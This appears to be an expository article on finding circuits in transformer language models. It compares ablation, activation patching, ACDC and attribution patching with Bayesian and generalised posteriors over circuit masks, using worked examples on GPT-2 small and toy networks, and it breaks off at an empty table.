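# Bayesian inference of circuits in neural networks, and how it compares with activation patching and sparse features

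## Circuits, interventions and Bayes' rule

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are parts of a network thought to carry out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Most methods for finding circuits return a single circuit, while a Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over candidates, which shows how strongly the evidence favours one over the others. Explicitly Bayesian work on circuits is still scarce and covers small networks, so any assessment of it has to draw on two better-developed lines of research: activation patching, which swaps internal values between two runs of a network, and sparse decomposition, which rewrites internal values or weights as sums of a few simpler parts.

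### The network as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding: an attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

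$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer the network turns the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a token with a higher logit is a more probable continuation.

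Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because outputs are added together, a component can directly use the output of any component in any earlier layer. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are summed.

The nodes of this computation graph are the components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can use its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is still a standard test subject in interpretability research, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used a graph of the model with 32,000 edges. Other graphs of the same network are equally legitimate. Their nodes can be whole layers, single neurons, or a separate copy of each head for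 every token position, and a circuit in one graph may have no exact counterpart in another.

Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not divide naturally along architectural lines, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations (the network's internal values) that each stand for one property of the input. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other only a little. Sparse autoencoders are the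 usual tool for recovering such features. The hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse-autoencoder features do, so neurons remain a possible choice of unit.

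### One behaviour and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small on a task they named indirect object identification. An example prompt is "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The behaviour is that the network continues with the name that occurs once rather than the name that occurs twice. The researchers generated a large dataset of such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The metric is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

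Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The network preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Its probability for the right name averaged only 49%, however, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the same task. A circuit that explains one of these numbers may not explain the others, so a claim about a circuit needs to specify the dataset and metric.

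A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph. Wang and colleagues proposed one with 26 attention heads, which they described as carrying out a short algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Their output goes to another group of heads, which makes later heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence.

### Ablation, masks and faithfulness

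To test such a proposal, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Switching off a component means ablating it: replacing its output with an uninformative value. Zero is the obvious choice, but later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used averages. For each component they took its mean output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in place of the two. The average keeps the grammar of the sentence and loses the information about which name occurs twice. (Activation patching takes the replacement value from another individual run.)

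A mask records which components stay. It is a list of $n$ values, one per component, with $m_i = 1$ for a component that the researcher keeps and $m_i = 0$ for one to ablate. If $a_i$ is the component's normal output and $\bar a_i$ the replacement, the masked network uses

$$\tilde a_i = m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar a_i .$$

Masks can also cover edges. Some methods allow mask values between 0 and 1, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) lets a "soft" circuit assign any real number to an edge.

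Faithfulness measures how closely the network's behaviour matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full network's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. Conmy and colleagues instead compared the whole distribution over next tokens, using the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a stricter version, which requires the circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's at every point of a continuous region of inputs. They certify this with software for proving properties of networks.

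High faithfulness is weaker evidence for a circuit than it may seem. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit that left out several groups of heads, and it fell short of the network by only 0.1, less than their full circuit did. The cruder circuit did worse than the full one only when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the network and compared what was left.

### Why nobody tries every mask

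With $n$ components there are $2^n$ masks. For 24 components that is 16,777,216, which would take under five hours to test at a thousand masks per second. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ masks, and for 32,000 edges the number of masks has more than 9,600 digits.

Ablating components one at a time and keeping those that matter is a shortcut that can be badly wrong. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations of four heads in the first layer of a transformer that scored 0.843 on a test task. Ablating the heads singly reduced accuracy to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. Those losses add up to 0.366, but ablating all four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.692, to 0.151. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Single ablations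 would understate the importance of both sets of heads.

Another approach is to start with the whole network and delete components for as long as the result stays faithful. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example where this can miss the smallest circuit. Their network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or, so equal terms cancel in pairs. The whole network outputs $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ and is a faithful circuit by itself. Adding two components that each compute $x_1$ gives another faithful circuit, because their outputs cancel, but deleting any one of the three components makes this circuit unfaithful. A search that deletes one component at a time can therefore stop at three components when one is enough. Trying all 64 masks would find the smallest circuit, but 16 of them reproduce the network exactly, so the faithful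 circuit is not unique.

A better exact algorithm is also unlikely to make the general case tractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are NP-hard for MLPs, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The search remains hard even in networks with only a few layers, and several of the hard versions are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, and the search may be easier in a particular trained network.

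Practical methods use heuristics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the common procedure as scoring or masking each edge, keeping one sparse subgraph as the circuit, and checking it by ablation or patching. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that this procedure assumes one mechanism per task and cannot return more than one, even if the network processes different examples differently.

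### Bayes' rule with two heads

Bayes' rule is the standard way to keep several hypotheses in play and reweigh them as evidence comes in. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} .$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The denominator sums likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, so the posteriors add up to 1.

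Suppose that exactly one of two heads, A or B, carries the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and give each a prior of 0.5. A researcher ablates A on one prompt and notes whether the logit difference drops by more than half. Say that this happens on 80% of prompts if A carries the name, and on 10% if B does, because ablation also disturbs things unrelated to the name. The researcher sees a drop. The posterior for A is then

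$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89 .$$

If a second prompt shows no drop, the likelihoods for that prompt are 0.2 and 0.9, and the posterior for A falls to 0.64.

The 80% and the 10% describe variation between prompts, and a researcher would have to estimate or assume them. Repeating the ablation on one prompt would not supply them, because a trained network of this kind is deterministic and gives the same result every time. The second update also assumes that the two prompts are independent given the hypothesis. Sentences from the same template are not independent, and counting a thousand near-copies as separate evidence would push the posterior much too close to 0 or 1. Where no true likelihood exists, some methods weight the prior by a score such as exp(−loss), which is higher for circuits with lower error. The result is called a generalised posterior,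 and its probabilities depend on how the researcher scales the score.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest a third hypothesis, that both heads carry the name and either suffices alone. Let the priors be 0.4 for A alone, 0.4 for B alone and 0.2 for both. The researcher ablates A and sees no drop. The likelihoods of this result under the three hypotheses are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the posteriors are 0.13, 0.58 and 0.29.

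The most probable hypothesis is B alone, so a method that returns one circuit would return B. The inclusion probability of a component is the total posterior probability of all circuits that contain it. For B it is 0.58 + 0.29 = 0.87. For A it is 0.13 + 0.29 = 0.42, so A has a 42% chance of belonging to the true circuit even though it is absent from the most probable one. Inclusion probabilities need not sum to 1, because one circuit can contain many components. They also don't show which components occur together.

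Repeating the ablation of A would never help to choose between "B alone" and "both", because the two hypotheses predict the same result. Their probabilities stay in the prior ratio of 2 to 1. Ablating B does separate them. If that produces no drop either, the probability of "both" rises to 0.53, making it the most probable hypothesis.

### What the distribution is over

In the example, the circuit was unknown, the network's weights were fixed, and the probabilities were over subgraphs. Statisticians have long assigned probabilities to graphs of cause and effect in scientific data, where the inclusion probability of an edge is called its edge marginal. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) reports that a neural network trained to sample graphs gave edge marginals close to the exact ones. Those graphs describe the outside world rather than the inside of a network.

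"Bayesian" more often refers to a distribution over weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) states the rule as $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, where $w$ is the weights and $D$ is the training data. The predictions this posterior implies have no closed formula, so researchers approximate them, for instance with long chains of random samples. Interpretability work uses a local version, which covers only weights near the trained ones and favours those with low loss. The trained weights themselves are known, and the distribution describes which nearby weights would have fitted the data about as well. Drawing a conclusion about a circuit from it takes a further step.

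A distribution can also range over the features active on a single input. Sparse decomposition approximates an activation vector as $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ (here a dictionary, not a dataset) are feature directions and the entries of $z$ give the strength of each feature. If the dictionary has more features than $h$ has dimensions, many values of $z$ can fit the same $h$. A prior that favours values of $z$ with mostly zero entries, combined with a likelihood for the reconstruction error, gives a posterior $p(z \mid h)$. This posterior concerns what the network represents at one point in its computation, not which components use that representation.

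Other papers study whether networks themselves do Bayesian reasoning. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports small transformers whose predictions closely track exact posteriors on tasks where these can be computed. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), an attention layer with a fixed pattern combines evidence already present in the token vectors. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns against reading too much into the resemblance between attention and Bayesian averaging, since attention weights are not automatically posterior probabilities. The posterior in these papers is one the network may compute about its input, whereas in circuit inference the researcher computes a posterior about the network. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* located the heads responsible by ablating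 them one at a time, without computing a posterior over circuits.

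## What activation patching measures

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head carries, including information unrelated to the behaviour. Activation patching is more selective because the replacement value comes from a run on a second prompt that differs from the first in a chosen way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from an Italian version of the prompt helps locate where the network represents the language, while patching in values from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where it handles the landmark.

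### One experiment, step by step

Take the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and store the components' outputs.
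2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored clean value. The network recomputes everything that depends on that component.

The logit difference (LD) is again "Mary" minus "John", in all three runs. The normalised effect of the patch is

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

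A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.4 on the corrupted one, and patching in one head's clean output raises the corrupted prompt's logit difference to 0.8. The head's score is then (0.8 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 0.6. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head and average the scores over many pairs of prompts.

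The 0.6 is an effect size, not a 60% chance that the head belongs to the circuit. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule with two heads, a drop in the logit difference counted as evidence only because its frequency was given under each hypothesis, 80% or 10%. Patching measures the drop but doesn't supply those frequencies or a prior over circuits, so it doesn't give the probability that any circuit is the right one.

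The score can mislead even as an effect size. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the network, because the corrupted run starts with a much higher logit for the wrong answer. In the example, a patch that left the two names tied would move the logit difference from −3.4 to 0 and score 0.49, without carrying any information about the right name. They recommend also looking at the logits of the two answers separately. Probabilities are hard to compare for a different reason, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

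### Whether a component is needed or enough

Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean value. Suppose that noising the same head lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.9, a loss of 0.7 out of a gap of 7.0. Noising the head then removes only 10% of the behaviour, although denoising it restores 60%. This can happen if another head carries the same information.

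Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with logic gates. Suppose component C works only if A and B are both intact. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising just one has no effect. A researcher who patches single components in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these cases.

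Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole circuit. In a toy example of theirs, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its stored value already includes the head's effect. Noising shows that the prediction depends on the head too.

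### How the replacement value changes the answer

A patching score depends on the difference between two prompts, so it misses components that respond the same way to both. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that makes the answer a country, because both prompts call for one. Similarly, the John-and-Mary prompts both repeat a name, so a head that signals only that some name occurs twice would score zero. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" in one prompt would remove the repetition there, and patching would then detect the head.

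Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens instead of changing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL as it completed factual statements. Both produced a peak in the scores of the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, noise made one first-layer head appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into abnormal internal states. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the score depends on the replacement value in any model, because it is defined relative to that value.

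### Path patching

A patched head influences every later component that uses its output, so ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that acts on the logits directly from one that works through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. To test a head's direct path to the logits, they replaced its output with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names and stopped the change from passing through any other attention head. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these name movers. Patching two others greatly increased it, because those heads normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers then looked for heads that influenced the name movers, and worked backwards through the network.

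Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter, and the test feeds a different input along all the others. Their measure is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when the other paths get the different input}}{\text{average change when all paths get it}}$$

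One test of the method used induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, a minimal explanation of this mechanism accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. Adding further paths through the first layer raised the figure to 48.6%. So an explanation can identify the right heads and still leave out inputs responsible for about half of their effect.

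### ACDC and its threshold

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph $G$ and works from the output back towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted run, and measures how far the output distribution moves. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

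$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the full network's predictions, averaged over the prompts. One test behaviour was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so thousands of deletions that each fall just below it can add up. The result can also depend on the order of the tests. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The output doesn't show that the deleted edge would have worked as well. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results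 in one experiment.

Each test takes a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) measured between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. The total can be lower than the number of edges because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges needs no further tests. For one behaviour, naming the capital of a given country, Khadka tried three thresholds and none gave a faithfulness of 0.9; the highest was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

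### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate from gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as an internal value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all internal values together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect of patching is

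$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $L$ is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. This first-order approximation assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate from the clean value to the corrupted one.

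That assumption often fails. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and actual patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The KL divergence can't serve as the loss, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced the problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

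$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. A toy case shows the difference. Let the network be a single number $a$ with loss $a^2$, a clean value of 0 and a corrupted value of 1. Patching raises the loss by 1. The gradient at the clean value is 0, so the first-order estimate is 0. With $m = 5$ the method evaluates the gradient at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which gives 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average, and hence the estimate, is 0.8.

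For GPT-2 small, the costs for one batch of prompt pairs are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each of the 144 heads | 146 | 0 |
| Patching each of the 32,491 edges | 32,493 | 0 |
| Path patching, per path | 1 or 2, plus 2 reusable runs to store values | 0 |
| ACDC, as Khadka measured it | 3,401 to 19,940 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, all edges | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with $m = 5$, all edges | 5, plus runs to store values | 5 |

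The edge count of 32,491 comes from Hanna and colleagues, who tested the methods on six tasks. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of plain attribution patching. On subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 80% of the network's performance, but both approximations levelled off at about 60% when the loss was the logit difference. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the real effects than the plain method's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better.

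Khadka's 2026 comparison shows a similar trade-off between computation and circuit size. To reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on the indirect-object task, ACDC needed 211 edges and EAP-IG needed 1,000. The gap was small on the task with years, where ACDC needed 84 edges and EAP-IG needed 100.

### Self-repair

All these methods assess a component by changing its value and measuring the effect, but the rest of the network may compensate for the change. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

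Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit of the correct token through its own output, leaving aside its influence on later components. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text removes this contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the patching score captures less than half of the head's contribution.

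Using a million tokens of ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads of Pythia-1B, an open research model, and in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the network did better after losing a head, so no fixed correction factor would recover a head's real contribution from its patching score. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies the other components' outputs. For this reason, even heads in the last layer, which have no later head or MLP to compensate for them, showed some repair.

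### How consistent and task-specific the circuits are

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these sets.

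| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that lies in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were stable but hardly specific to their task. Ablating a circuit usually did more harm than ablating random components of the same number and type, which would normally be evidence for the circuit. But ablating the circuit for an unrelated task did about as much harm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work on which every task depends. If so, the overlap reflects how the network works, and it would be wrong to call such a circuit the mechanism for addition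 or for indirect objects. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Averaging over examples can also hide how poorly a method explains each one. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits of 1,000 edges for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. One circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the network's overall performance, while circuits found separately for single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute the lower figure to noisy gradients and to the fact that the effects of single edges, like those of single heads, do not add up. Scoring edges one by one on a sentence can therefore miss a good circuit that exists. When EAP-IG failed on a sentence, running it on a paraphrase sometimes produced a small circuit that was faithful on the original.

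The choice of scoring method matters at least as much. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the network. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and MLP layers found by relevance patching and EAP-IG overlapped by only 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Both methods score and rank components, but neither gives a probability that would help a researcher decide between the two circuits.

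## A posterior distribution over circuits

An ablation experiment starts with a mask and measures how well the masked network performs. A posterior over circuits reverses this. It starts from the fact that the behaviour survived and gives a probability to each mask that could have been in place. For a mask $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m \mid \text{preserved}) = \frac{P(\text{preserved} \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(\text{preserved} \mid m')\,P(m')}$$

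Ablation supplies $P(\text{preserved} \mid m)$, and the researcher has to choose the prior $P(m)$.

Take a network with three components, A, B and C. It answers 95% of prompts correctly if C and at least one of A and B are intact. Otherwise it guesses between two answers and is right 50% of the time. Each mask keeps some of the components and removes the rest. Three of the eight masks work, named here by the components they keep: ABC, AC and BC. If all masks have the same prior probability, the posterior probability is 0.95/5.35 = 0.18 for each working mask and 0.5/5.35 = 0.09 for each failing mask.

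If a researcher repeatedly picks a mask and a prompt at random, and writes down the mask whenever the answer is right, AC will make up 18% of the list in the long run. The five failing masks together will make up 47%, because their guesses are often right. The posterior is correct, but it hardly separates the masks that work from those that don't.

The 0.18 is also not the probability that AC is the true circuit. In the earlier example with two heads, each hypothesis was a claim about the network, such as "only A carries the name". A mask is a setting that the researcher chooses, and the posterior describes which settings are associated with success. Inferring the mechanism requires a further assumption, such as that the true circuit is the smallest mask that works. In this network, AC and BC tie for smallest.

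### What is uncertain when every weight is readable

Probabilities can describe what researchers don't know about a network, even though they can read all of its weights and its outputs follow exactly from them. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) make the same point about numerical calculations in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*. One of their examples is the integral of $\exp(-\sin^2(3x) - x^2)$. A computer can evaluate this function at almost any point in nanoseconds, but the integral has no simple formula, and an algorithm that estimates it uses only finitely many points. Probability can describe the information that is still missing, even though nothing in the problem is random.

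Some of the missing information about a circuit is how it behaves on untested inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that researchers use a dataset to represent a task instead of defining the task formally. If a masked network is right on 95 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, its accuracy on the whole task could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Testing more prompts would narrow the range.

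The results of most masks are also unknown. The weights of GPT-2 small determine the result of every possible ablation of its heads, but there are $2 \times 10^{43}$ of these, too many to run. A posterior must therefore rely on assumptions about how untested masks resemble tested ones, and bad assumptions can make it overconfident. Hennig and colleagues show this for integrals, where a prior suited to very smooth functions gave error estimates that were much too small for a rougher one.

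If a researcher tested all eight masks of the three-component network on every prompt, ABC, AC and BC would still perform equally well, so the tests would not identify a single circuit. The same can happen with circuits in real language models.

### Prior times exp(−β × loss)

A generalised posterior can use measures of faithfulness that are not probabilities, such as the KL divergence or the loss in logit difference:

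$$P_\beta(m) \propto P(m)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta L(m)\big)$$

Here $L(m)$ is the loss of the network under mask $m$, and $\beta$ is a number of at least 0 that the researcher chooses. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that this is the only coherent way to update beliefs with a loss. Their main requirement is that two pieces of evidence must lead to the same posterior whether the researcher uses them together or one after the other. The exponential meets it because adding two losses multiplies the two weights. The same formula also gives the distribution $q$ that minimises

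$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[L(m)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P)$$

which is a compromise between low average loss and staying close to the prior. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a true likelihood and $\beta = 1$, the result is ordinary Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues also allow evidence that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that a value is close to zero. The result of an ablation on a fixed prompt can enter in the same way.

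The value of $\beta$ determines how strongly a difference in loss affects the posterior. If two masks have equal priors, the one with the lower loss is $\exp(\beta \times \text{difference in loss})$ times as probable as the other. At $\beta = 0$ the posterior equals the prior, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the masks with the lowest loss. If a researcher judges that a mask with a KL divergence of 0.1 should be ten times as probable as one with 0.3, then $\beta = \ln 10 / 0.2 \approx 11.5$, and this judgment fixes the ratios between all other masks. Bissiri and colleagues suggest judgments of this kind as one way to set $\beta$. Another is to choose it so that the posterior's intervals match conventional confidence intervals. They don't single out one method as the best, but *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) stresses that the posterior is interpretable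 only if $\beta$ is well chosen.

The number of prompts can also affect how concentrated the posterior is. If $L$ is a sum over prompts, including every prompt twice has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If $L$ is an average, the posterior doesn't become more concentrated as prompts accumulate, unless the researcher raises $\beta$.

*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies the formula to counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that would alter a model's output. The paper notes that generalised posteriors can come with guarantees about new data when they estimate a parameter, but it doesn't claim any for its explanations. For masks, such a guarantee would be about the loss on new prompts, but a mask can have low loss without matching the mechanism.

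### Three components and two priors

Replacing an accuracy $p$ with the odds $p/(1-p)$ is one way to separate good masks from bad ones. This gives a generalised posterior with the loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\beta = 1$. In the three-component network, the odds are 19 for a working mask and 1 for a failing one.

With a uniform prior, the weights add up to 3 × 19 + 5 × 1 = 62. Three working masks and one failing mask contain C, so its inclusion probability is 58/62 = 0.94. Two working masks and two failing ones contain A, which gives 40/62 = 0.65, and the same holds for B. Separately, these probabilities are modest evidence for A and for B. The distribution over whole masks also shows that at least one of the two has to stay, because the probability that a mask contains neither is only 2/62 = 0.03, whereas it would be 0.13 if A and B were independent.

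Now suppose the researcher expects small circuits and gives each component a prior inclusion probability of 0.2. The posterior inclusion probabilities fall to 0.65 for C and 0.40 each for A and B. Keeping only the components above 0.5 would leave C alone, and that mask fails. The two most probable masks, AC and BC, each have probability 0.26, and both work.

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, studied this rule for choosing variables in linear regression. They proved that it gives the best single model for prediction under fairly strict conditions, such as uncorrelated variables, and found that it often predicts better than the most probable model when those conditions don't hold. They also described a case where it fails, in which $k$ variables are nearly identical and each candidate model contains at most one of them. Each variable then has an inclusion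 probability of about $1/k$, so for $k \geq 3$ the rule drops them all. They recommend also looking at joint inclusion probabilities, which measure how often variables occur together. In an example with equally correlated variables, *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) found that the best choice depends more on these joint probabilities as the correlation rises.

The choice of $\beta$ also affects whether the rule fails:

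| $\beta$ | C, uniform prior | A and B, uniform prior | C, prior of 0.2 | A and B, prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
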